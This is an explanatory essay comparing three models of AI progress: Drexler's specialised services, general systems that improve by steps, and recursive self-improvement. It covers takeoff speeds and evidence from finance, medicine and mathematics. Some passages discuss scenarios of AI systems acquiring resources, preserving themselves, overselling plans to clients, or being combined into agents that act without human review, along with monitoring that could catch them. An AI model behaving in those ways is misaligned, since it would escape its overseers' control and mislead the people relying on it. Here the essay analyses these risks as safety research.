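# Three models of the path to advanced AI: specialised systems, general systems and self-improvement

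## The three models and what each predicts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people would otherwise have to think. Forecasters disagree about when AI will match people and, more fundamentally, about how AI systems will develop into ones that can do most of what people do for a living. The endpoint is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that at least matches people at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The boundary is fuzzy because "almost all" and "relevant" are open to interpretation. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and forecasters dispute its speed.

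In one model, AI surpasses people at most work through specialised systems, each built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. In a hospital at that point, for example, one system might read the scans, another schedule the operating theatres and a third write to the insurers. When the hospital needed something new, it would order a system from a service that specialises in making them. No single system could do all these jobs, and none could be identified as the one that overtook people. AI would have overtaken them as the list of tasks that some system did well grew to include most tasks. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the fullest version of this model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

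In a second model, a handful of companies each sell a general system, meaning one AI system that does many unrelated kinds of cognitive work, such as checking contracts and debugging payroll software. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that last year's release could do 45 per cent of office work as well as a person and this year's can do 55 per cent. AI has then come to match people at most office work, but this year looks much like the one before. Rivals sell something nearly as good within months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for a smooth path of this kind.

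In the third model, AI takes over the work of improving AI. Each improvement makes the systems better at producing the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. For example, in January one company's systems might already do nearly all of its research, from choosing the experiments to writing the code, while hospitals and law firms look much as they did a year earlier. By December the company would have systems that beat people at almost everything, with most of the gain coming in the last few weeks. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for this model in 1965. In its strong form, called an intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating without more outside input. Well-informed people hold versions of this view now. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to produce so much progress in one year that AI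 will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

### How developers make systems more capable

All three models start from the same engineering, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values, and training adjusts these values whenever the network predicts badly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, where "model" has the engineers' sense of a trained network. The base model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

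In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the developer sets tasks, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers instead of a human. An agent combines a trained model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and software that lets it plan and act over many steps with little supervision.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest systems. Algorithmic progress means better methods, and a method that achieves the same capability with less computation is called a compute multiplier. Estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put these gains at about threefold a year, with a possible range of twofold to sixfold. Multiplying the growth in training compute by these gains gives the growth in effective compute, which on those figures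 is between 10 and 30 times a year. Training compute depends on chips and money, but algorithmic progress depends on research, so it matters a great deal whether people or AI systems do that research.

### Three separate questions

Outsiders can't easily tell whether ability sits in one system or in many. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes behind a single chat window, so it looks like one system. Modern AI can also look more divided than it is. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, techniques that seem aimed at separate capabilities mostly harness one process, the training of a predictor on a very large body of data. That common origin does not settle how companies will package the resulting skills. Experts also differ on which systems count as general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3, which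 predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because users can adapt it to many tasks in biology, but it is a specialised system by the definition used above.

Another question is whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend, and researchers measure it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happen at once. If a score has risen one point a year for a decade and a single release adds ten points, that is a ten-year discontinuity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's own figures that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The fit is two joined straight segments with different slopes, so it describes faster progress without a discontinuity.

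Whether progress looks gradual or sudden also depends on what one measures. General systems suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance was improving steadily. A smooth average can hide many jumps in particular skills, and a jump in one skill is little evidence of how the average is changing.

The remaining question is whether people, people with AI help, or AI alone will do the research. AI research automation covers everything from code and experiments to analysis and ideas, and it can be far advanced in one of these while barely begun in another. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a threshold beyond which AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention. A looser definition requires only that each improvement help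 to produce the next, which can happen with many people still involved. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree on whether self-improvement has begun there. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the sensible middle position that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it is still useful to mark the point where people are dropping out of the process and the pace is clearly picking up.

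There are twelve possible combinations of answers to three questions: whether there is one system or many, whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps, and which of three possible answers describes who does the research. The three models cover only some of these combinations, and not always the ones a newcomer would guess. In Drexler's model, CAIS, AI improves AI without any single system improving itself, although the model sounds like a tame world of narrow tools under human management. Its services include some that do AI research, which is why the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of the field's public work, describes the result as recursive technological improvement.

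### Continuous does not mean slow

For years people called smooth takeoff "slow" and sudden takeoff "fast", and the labels have misled many readers. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* sets out a common test of continuity, under which takeoff counts as continuous if world economic output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 per cent. So even the "slow" case includes four years of growth at about six times the 3 per cent rate, and growth may speed up again after that.

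Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy instead defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. Davidson expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply.

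A smooth takeoff may even be quicker than a sudden one in calendar time, because useful AI exists early and helps build more AI, whereas on a sudden path nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes this case tentatively. Calendar time may be the wrong measure of whether people will have time to react, though. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* suggests measuring how much work people can get done during takeoff, which could be much more in a year with capable AI assistants than in a year without them.

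### Where the models combine and where they conflict

The models can also apply in sequence. General systems could improve by steps until they are good enough to do AI research, after which the self-improvement model would apply. A specialised system could also start the self-improvement loop. Mowshowitz explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over AI research while remaining narrow, from a later system that could automate all white-collar work. On that account, the narrow system quickly leads to the broad one.

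The three models can also be combined at a single date. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judged all four plausible. In the accelerating scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and contributes more and more to its own development, but robots still lag behind people at physical work unless they were built for the specific task. This scenario therefore includes general systems, specialised systems and self-improvement.

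The models conflict on three questions, which are narrower than the rhetoric suggests. The first is whether a specialised or a general system does a given task best on a given budget. The second is whether a research loop keeps accelerating or runs out of easy gains. The third is whether any release is far above the trend. A person can answer one of these questions without answering the others, although evidence on one often shifts the odds on the rest.

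### Cottier and Shah's map of the hypotheses

Much of this sorting goes back to *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its overseer intends, and the field already had many arguments for why that might go badly. The paper presents the disputed hypotheses as boxes in a diagram, with arrows showing how evidence about one bears on another. An arrow means that one hypothesis supports another without proving it, so a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

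The box on modularity or integration is about whether a collection of modular systems with distinct interfaces is more competent than a single integrated system, holding resources constant. Without that condition, the modular systems could win just because they had more resources. Cottier and Shah treat the choice as almost the same as the one between specialisation and generality.

They divide discontinuity into two boxes, one for a jump on the way to AGI and one for a jump starting from AGI. The first would most likely come from a new algorithmic insight, a change of architecture or a sudden increase in resources, and the second from the system's ability to improve itself. Either would leave people less opportunity to correct course, but the causes and the warning signs differ. Published work had rarely made this distinction clearly, and much of it still refers to "the" discontinuity.

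On research, the map contrasts a single system that improves through its own research and self-modification with distributed automation of AI research. Both are feedback loops, but they differ in whether the gains accumulate in one system or spread across many.

Parts of the map are out of date. Both discontinuity boxes use the phrase "discontinuous, explosive growth", which ties suddenness to speed, and both concern AGI that behaves like a single goal-directed agent, which brings in a further question. Another box covers whether AI systems would continue to lack broad capabilities, persistence and long-term goals across domains. AI systems now have broad capabilities, as companies sell single systems that write code, hold conversations in many languages and solve graduate-level science problems. Agents have since narrowed the gaps in persistence and long-term goals.

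### What an observer would see

Smooth capability curves do little to separate the models. They fit specialised systems and stepwise general systems equally well, and they also fit the early stage of a self-improvement loop. Better evidence is who does the research and whether the leading firm is pulling away from the rest. Both are hard to observe because outsiders know little about the systems that companies use only internally, a gap the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out.

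How much warning people get depends on both the shape and the speed of takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, if takeoff is gradual, it will become obvious that a revolution is under way before the situation turns disastrous, and people will have time to prepare. A three-year takeoff like the one Davidson forecast would leave rather little time. The self-improvement entries below describe the strong form of that model; a loop that fades early would look much more like the middle column.

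| Observable | Many specialised systems | General systems that improve by steps | AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where skill sits | Across many systems, each strong at a small family of tasks | In a few systems, each good at most kinds of work | At first in the systems that do AI research, later in whatever they build |
| Shape of capability curves | A separate curve for each task, crossing human level in different years | A rise across many tasks at once, perhaps steep, with no release far above trend | An upward bend as AI takes over research, then ever steeper growth and possibly a jump |
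| Spread between firms | Different firms lead at different tasks | A few leaders, months apart | A small lead widens, because the leader's research also runs faster |
| Who does AI research | People and many specialised research services, spread over many firms | People, with growing help from AI | AI, with people dropping out of the loop |
| How much warning | Probably years, but scattered over many industries and easy to miss in total | Probably years, with weaker systems showing milder forms of later problems | Perhaps only months, with the earliest signs inside the leading company |

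## Progress through many specialised systems

Drexler developed the CAIS model between 2016 and 2018, in documents that circulated among AI safety researchers. These researchers usually pictured advanced AI as a single artificial mind with its own goals, which acts in the world and rewrites itself to pursue those goals better. This is an agent in a stronger sense than the one engineers use. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts instead from the fact that AI systems are products that people make through research and development.

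To develop an AI system, engineers pick a problem, decide what range of designs to search, choose a measure of success, train the system and test the result. These are separate tasks, and a person can do one without being good at all of them. Someone who designs chips, for example, need not know how to write a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing systems. Most people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) already believe that AI will eventually be able to do every task that people do. If they are right, AI will also take over the parts of AI development that people still do, one at a time, until people do little more than describe what they want and judge the results.

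By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training procedures. People still defined the range these programs searched, and Drexler expected that to last for some time. But even a narrow search tool lets researchers try out their ideas faster, including ideas for better tools.

The logic is hard to fault if one accepts the premise, but the argument depends almost entirely on that premise. It doesn't establish when progress will happen or how fast. Drexler acknowledges this and considers it a strength, because the argument holds regardless of which tasks AI can do first.

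### Recursive improvement without a self

Drexler argues that automated research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he sees no obvious limit to the pace once enough of the tasks are automated. He thinks the feedback loop can run across several systems and doesn't have to run inside one mind. One system builds another, a third tests it, and the new version replaces the old. Drexler had earlier taken a similar approach in nanotechnology. He first described machines that copy themselves, then, after fears that such machines might run out of control, recommended factories in which no single machine can copy itself.

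His reasoning is partly about engineering. A self-improving agent would need every ability that an automated research industry needs, and its makers would also have to combine them in one tightly integrated machine that runs on its own. Anyone who could build such an agent could more easily have used the same technology to speed up ordinary research, and would probably have done so first.

Drexler also thinks that people can supervise the loop without slowing it. Basic research produces algorithms and building blocks that need not interact with the outside world, so people can set its direction and monitor it from outside without approving each step. Applications need much closer involvement, because developing them includes finding out what the customer wants. The claim about basic research is less convincing than the one about applications, because monitoring helps only if people can follow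 what they see, and research at machine speed might leave them far behind even with AI tools.

### Why making new services counts as general intelligence

A collection of narrow systems is not generally intelligent if none of them can do the next unfamiliar task. Drexler answers that developing a new system is itself a task, so another AI service can do it.

Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and a surgeon intelligent for operating well. Humans combine the two abilities, but software developers routinely separate them. A training process learns, then produces a finished product that need not learn anything more. Drexler regards general intelligence as an open-ended ability to acquire new abilities. An automated development service has that ability even if none of its products do, so he regards the "comprehensive" in his model's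 name as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

He pictures the range of possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a job that no existing service can do. A request that falls through a gap lands on a second layer of tiles, which are services that build other services. These tiles are larger, but they are slower and use more resources the first time, because building a service takes data and computation.

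The system needs a way to match each request to the right service. Drexler suggests embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent things, with similar things getting similar numbers. The Chinese retailer Alibaba was already using them to match customers with products among billions of items. Matching is the least developed part of the model, because finding the right shoes for a shopper is much easier than working out which dozen services, in which order, would produce a new medicine.

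### A drug project as a set of services

Rohin Shah, who drew up the map of hypotheses with Cottier, defines a service as an AI system that delivers limited results for some task, within limits on resources and time (Shah 2019, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*). Drexler's main examples are engineering design and medical research. The project below and its figures are invented, but it follows the structure Drexler describes. A small company wants a drug for a liver disease and rents all the AI it needs.

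| Service | What it delivers | Limits | What people decide next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | A ranked list of proteins that a drug might act on, with the evidence for each | 2 days, $5,000 | Scientists choose two proteins |
| Molecular design | Candidate molecules, each simulated and scored against the company's requirements | 1 week, $200,000 | Chemists strike out any that look unsafe |
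| Criticism, from a rival supplier | A list of faults in the remaining designs | 1 day, $10,000 | The project leader picks 40 molecules to make |
| Laboratory testing | Results for the 40 molecules in cell cultures | 6 weeks, $600,000 | The board decides whether to pay for animal tests |
| Trial planning, after the animal tests | Three plans for a human trial, with costs and risks | 3 days, $20,000 | The company picks a plan, and regulators approve or refuse it |

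Suppose the chemists find that no available service can predict how liver cells absorb this family of molecules, so they order one. A development service agrees with them on what the new system must predict and how accurately, gathers data, trains several candidates and tests them on results it had held back. The chemists get a finished version, which doesn't change until somebody replaces it.

If the developers reward the planning service whenever a client adopts its plan, they will get a system that oversells its plans. Drexler proposes scoring each plan on how well it would work if the client adopted it, so that the system gains nothing by being persuasive. He admits that the market may reward persuasive systems anyway, much as it rewards false news stories that hold people's attention.

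Drexler offers this way of working as an answer to an example from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. Soares imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and pointed out that the instruction would not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody would develop medical research as one task for one system. Spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients all call for human oversight, much of which the law already requires. This is a good reply for medicine, but it is weaker for fields where the law does not require such oversight.

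### The case for modularity

Drexler's safety argument rests on the limits in the table. AI safety researchers had long worried that almost any ambitious goal would give a machine reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Drexler points out that this holds for goals that reach far into the future. A system with one paragraph to translate gains nothing from acquiring resources, and trying to do so would make it slower and worse at translating. Training that rewards speed and quality should therefore remove such effort, leaving optimised components with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Shah compares this to refining a racing car and a bus, which makes each better at its own job but no closer to being an all-purpose vehicle. But he adds that the worry was mainly about systems that go on learning or planning while in use, which Drexler's distinction between learning and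 competence doesn't cover.

The economic argument is the old one for the division of labour. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little knowledge in common, so different people can learn them at the same time, and merging their daily work would gain almost nothing. Drexler expects the same of machines. He cites a translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of thousands. Without being assigned specialities, the networks came to handle different features of grammar and meaning, and the arrangement increased the model's capacity about a thousandfold. This example supports him less than he suggests, because the small networks were parts of one system. It shows that dividing labour is useful, but not that the labour should be divided among separate products.

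Centralised learning is another advantage. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with cars trained centrally. If a million cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers it a million times faster than a single car could, and each car bears a millionth of the training cost. The centre can also test updates before any car receives them.

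Modularity also makes systems easier to check, even when nobody understands how the parts work. Engineers can test a component alone, replace it, or have a rival supplier's system attack it. They can limit the information it receives, which also limits what it can pass on. They can also monitor which services call on which others. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production can be expected to call on services that prepare and deliver food, but a call to one that synthesises nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

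### Would a single integrated system work better?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that many hard tasks could be split into parts. For example, while writing his critique he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression shifted as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays would share that job.

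Ngo accepted the use of modules, but he thought it uncompetitive to require that people specify each module's role, or even understand it, when training finds better arrangements by itself. People also use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and if many services need the same faculties, merging them is more efficient. The writer Gwern Branwen had made a related argument in 2016 that a system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, so it should learn faster than a tool that waits for instructions.

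Shah pointed out that end-to-end training, in which one network learns to go from raw input to finished result, had beaten systems that people built in stages, first in computer vision and then in language. He expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches tend to work sooner and with less computation. Once somebody could build a single general agent, he expected it to outperform the services at most tasks.

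Drexler answers that services can share components without merging. A driving system that learns only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball. A separate component that models human behaviour can learn about that from playgrounds, and then be used in the car and many other products. He also asks what end-to-end training would mean for a system that must drive, hold a witty conversation and do AI research, given how badly skills then carried over from one video game to another. The question was fair in 2019, but developers have since found an answer he did not foresee. They train one network on an enormous range of text and adapt it afterwards.

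### Could agents arise anyway?

Even if AI services prevail at first, they might turn into the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. In a scenario Ngo described, a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, so the firm has little reason to keep one. The firm puts its AI services under one overseeing system and tells that system to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no natural end.

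Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous, but doubts that competition makes it necessary. He expects machines to take control where speed matters, as in steering a missile or trading shares. Strategy is slower, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options. He cites American nuclear strategy, which provides for an immediate response but which planners have revised over decades. He expects senior people to keep their authority, if only because they will want to. That seems right for presidents and generals, but shareholders may be more willing to replace a senior manager if it saves a salary.

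A system of services might also behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler accepts that the services as a whole will tend to preserve themselves, improve and gather resources, as the world economy does, but he denies that this gives them a will, just as an ecosystem has none. The comparison with the economy is only partly reassuring, since economies cause a lot of unintended harm. Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and calls for more research on how one might develop from the other.

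Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a harder objection in the discussion under Shah's summary. Drexler expects a period in which people have superhuman services but no superhuman agents, and can use the services to prepare defences. Dai asked why nobody would build an agent out of the services as soon as they existed. Drexler's report already includes services for strategic planning, and a person in a hurry could send the plans straight to other machines without any human reading them. Shah defended Drexler by saying that current methods produced systems with short planning horizons and that long-term planning might need a new idea. But the services needed new ideas too, and Dai saw no reason for the one behind long-term planning to come last. Shah conceded that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. Dai's argument is stronger, and the expectation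 that services will arrive well before agents is among the weakest parts of Drexler's model.

Another objection is that services might not stay separate. If a single learning method could pick up any task quickly, every service could be the same program with different training. Drexler replies that being able to learn any task is different from having learned them all. Time, data and computation are limited, so copies of the same learner would still end up with different skills. He also argues that better learning does not create goals, so a stronger learner inside a translation service would just make it a better translator. Even so, somebody with such a method could build a general agent before services had captured most of the profits, and would have good commercial reasons to try.

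### What Drexler kept and what he changed

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, one month after Drexler's report came out. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, turned out to be a partial version of that single learning method. About four years later, Drexler reviewed most of the report to see which of its claims still held.

He judged that the abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, although the technology was nothing like what he had expected. Companies were selling AI as services, and improvements still came from research and development, which now included using language models to produce some of the training data for other language models. He also counted one prediction as fulfilled. The report had proposed that AI systems use a model of what people approve of, learned from large collections of text and video, and language models could already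 provide such a model.

Drexler conceded more than this verdict suggests. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, and some readers took this to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every job. But a single model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can fit a general model to a role by further training or by instructions alone. He admitted that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to be worth building. General agents also looked easier to develop than he had thought. And since language models can play almost any character, they could play a dangerous one, regardless of how a rational system would behave.

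He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be worth more than an equally capable organisation of limited ones. In 2019 he presented his model as both a description of how AI develops and a recommendation. Now that one network can hold so many skills, his case depends more on the recommendation. His advice is that developers should give each copy a limited job and have other systems check the work, even if the underlying model is general.

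The feedback loop needed much less revision, because it never depended on the parts being narrow. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler illustrates it with ordinary research tools. Researchers once worked out by hand the calculus used to adjust a network's values, and had to repeat the work for each family of models. Software such as Theano automated this step, which allowed many more people to enter the field. Better methods for choosing training settings were often at least ten times more efficient than trying a grid of combinations. Drexler writes that removing one bottleneck brings only a modest gain, but removing all of them would be a revolution. He no longer doubts that AI will automate research tasks comprehensively, and is uncertain only about when.

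By Drexler's account, AI already improves itself recursively in the looser sense, through thousands of tools, with people making most of the connections between them. Language models now make some of these connections too, by interpreting requests, judging results and operating other tools. The 2019 report had only sketched this coordinating work. Some critics expect the tools to merge into one opaque system that acts for itself. Drexler replies in the essay that capable people are working hard to prevent this, and that their efforts are "probably adequate".

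## Whether general systems beat specialised ones

Since Drexler published his report in 2019, companies have built specialised and general systems for many of the same jobs. The general systems have mostly done better in language, code and mathematics, which counts against the first model as a forecast. Specialised systems still lead where the data look nothing like text, and they can be cheaper for one small job repeated an enormous number of times.

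### Why one training run can serve many tasks

A network that learns to predict a chemistry textbook, a court judgment and a forum thread has to learn grammar, some arithmetic and a good deal about how people give reasons. Those skills help with all three texts and with others the network never saw, which researchers call transfer. A developer who later wants the model to read insurance claims may need only a few hundred examples or a page of instructions, because the model can already read other text.

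Suppose pretraining a general model costs P, adapting it to one task costs a, and building a separate system for that task costs s. For n tasks, the general route is cheaper when P + na < ns, that is, when n > P / (s − a). With invented figures of $1 billion for P, $100,000 for a and $5 million for s, it is cheaper from the 205th task onwards. A hospital that rents the model pays only a small fraction of P, so the general route may be cheaper for it from the first task. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, argues similarly in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a single company's needs are too small to justify a dedicated model, so the opportunity is in software that feeds the company's information to a general one.

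The calculation changes for tasks that people run very often, because a large model usually costs more per use. If each use costs a cent with the general system and a tenth of a cent with the specialised one, the specialised system earns back its extra $4.9 million of development after about 540 million uses. No law firm will ever read that many contracts, but a big email provider filters that many messages in a day.

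If current techniques mostly harness one trained predictor, as Pachocki claims, there is reason to expect transfer to keep working. Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as the same thing, which follows from information theory. A program that gives the next word a probability p can store that word in about −log₂ p bits. A word with an even chance takes one bit, and a word with one chance in 1,024 takes ten, so better predictions make smaller files. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-word predictors are interchangeable with compressors that keep their inputs in order, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also cites experiments in which models that compressed better scored better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

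One experiment Pass cites compared a general system directly with specialised ones. Researchers used a language model with 70 billion adjustable values, trained mostly on text, to compress pictures and speech. It shrank image patches to 43 per cent of their raw size, against 59 per cent for the image format PNG, and speech to 16 per cent, against 30 per cent for the audio format FLAC. This is striking evidence of transfer from text to other kinds of data. But PNG and FLAC are tiny programs, and they do far better than the model if the size of the compressor is counted.

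*The Bitter Lesson* argues for general methods rather than general systems, so it doesn't settle whether general systems beat specialised ones, though people often cite it as if it did. In that essay Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. One of his examples is chess. The methods that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, and Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The winning machine could only play chess, so it was a specialised system that used a general method.

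So the lesson favours learning and search over hand-written expertise, whether a system does one task or many. It favours general systems over specialised ones only if the data for any single task run out long before the data for all tasks combined. This is plausible in finance, where companies publish a limited number of annual reports, but much less plausible in weather forecasting.

### Finance, medicine and the olympiads

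In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on text that was slightly more than half financial. Later that year researchers compared published results on questions about the figures in company reports. Bloomberg's model had answered 43 per cent correctly, and OpenAI's general model GPT-4 answered 76 per cent without seeing any worked examples. Older models trained only to pick out the names of people and companies were still better at that task.

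A general model also beat a specialised one on medical exam questions. Med-PaLM 2, a general Google model given extra medical training, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 with no extra medical training. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and used its most common answer over several attempts. Both systems were tested on the same exam, but answering exam questions is very different from treating patients.

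Neither comparison holds resources constant, which was Cottier and Shah's condition. GPT-4 was probably trained with far more computation than Bloomberg's model. The comparisons do show which available system does the job better, and that is arguably more useful for forecasting what companies will use.

General systems scored higher at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, than specialised systems had on the 2024 problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first translated the problems by hand into formal languages, chiefly Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems solved four of the six problems, one of them only after three days, and finished a point short of a gold medal. In 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five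 of that year's six problems within the students' time limit, reading the questions and writing the proofs in English.

OpenAI's results in programming contests also favour general systems. The company adapted a model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and gave it hand-designed strategies for choosing which programs to submit. It scored 213 points under the contest rules. OpenAI's later general model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems without such strategies, well above the gold threshold. But o3 also had more training, so generality doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (August 2025) presented a single system as the best available at coding, mathematics, writing, health and vision.

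Transfer from pretraining can't explain all of this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's own loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On that reading, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining made those methods possible, but developers still had to train particular skills into the model.

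### General models in mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, by one unreleased model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

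The problems came from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems, special cases for another 27 per cent, and complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute-force search.

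Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 for each result. The model solved about one problem in eleven, so if failures cost as much as successes, the full cost per result was perhaps $1,000 to $11,000. That would still be far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take. No specialised system has a comparable record across so many branches of mathematics.

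The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on one line. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the same family of models that the company sells for programming and office work. He published it as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

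### Many skills in one system, or one skill behind many

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, objected that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how its model worked. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he allowed that the system might be a real step towards AGI, but said it might instead be a clever use of Lean and artificially generated training data in a field where computers can check the answers, "with no generality whatsoever".

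The objection is weaker against Claude, which plainly does other kinds of work, than against an unreleased model, but it shows that the word "general" is ambiguous. A company could train a network separately on proofs, code and medical questions, and sell the result as one product. Or training on proofs could make the network better at medicine. Both would look like a general system to a customer, but only the second would let a forecaster treat progress in mathematics as a sign of progress in, say, management, where nobody can check an answer by computer.

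The uneven abilities of current systems suggest that separate training explains much of what they can do. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answers, as in mathematics and programming, where models have improved most. A review quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed a large team of helper agents well for two hours while it built a new level for a video game. It then stopped to ask the user which of two internal video files one of its reviewers should write to, a question the user could not answer.

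People's abilities are uneven too, but in ways that other people can predict. An engineer who could run that project would know not to ask the client about file names. With AI, a superb result on one task is much weaker evidence of ability on a similar task, so a single system can overtake people at different jobs in different years. The specialised model is therefore still right that AI overtakes people job by job, even where general systems replace specialised ones.

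### Where specialised systems still lead

A general model asked for a protein's shape does best to run AlphaFold or one of its successors, which learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Weather forecasting is similar. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began supplementing its physical simulations with a network trained on decades of weather records. The network turns grids of temperature, wind and pressure into another grid, and training on web pages gives a system little practice at that task.

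There is little reason to test a chatbot against a weather-forecasting network, so the evidence here is which tools professionals choose to use. Their choice of specialised tools doesn't show that the specialised-systems model is right as a whole, because a general system that can call a protein predictor when needed offers users both through a single system.

Robotics falls somewhere between the general and specialised approaches. Sequoia Capital's page contrasts McGrew's 2016 effort to teach a robot to play draughts, which was far from commercial use, with robots from the company Physical Intelligence, which can fold laundry and do other chores. It attributes the change to language and vision models. Physical Intelligence starts with a network trained on pictures and text and then trains it on robot movements, so the specialised training builds on a general model.

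Comparisons of general and specialised systems that hold resources constant are rare, and the best-known one had mixed results. In 2019 Facebook researchers trained networks of the same size on different numbers of languages. Increasing the number from 7 to 15 improved results, especially for languages with little training text. Increasing it to 100 made results worse, and average accuracy on a test of reasoning fell from about 72 per cent with 7 languages to 68 per cent with 100. Larger networks recovered some of the loss. Generality helps when tasks share skills and hurts when they compete for a network's limited capacity, but in recent years developers have mostly been able to add capacity by building larger networks.

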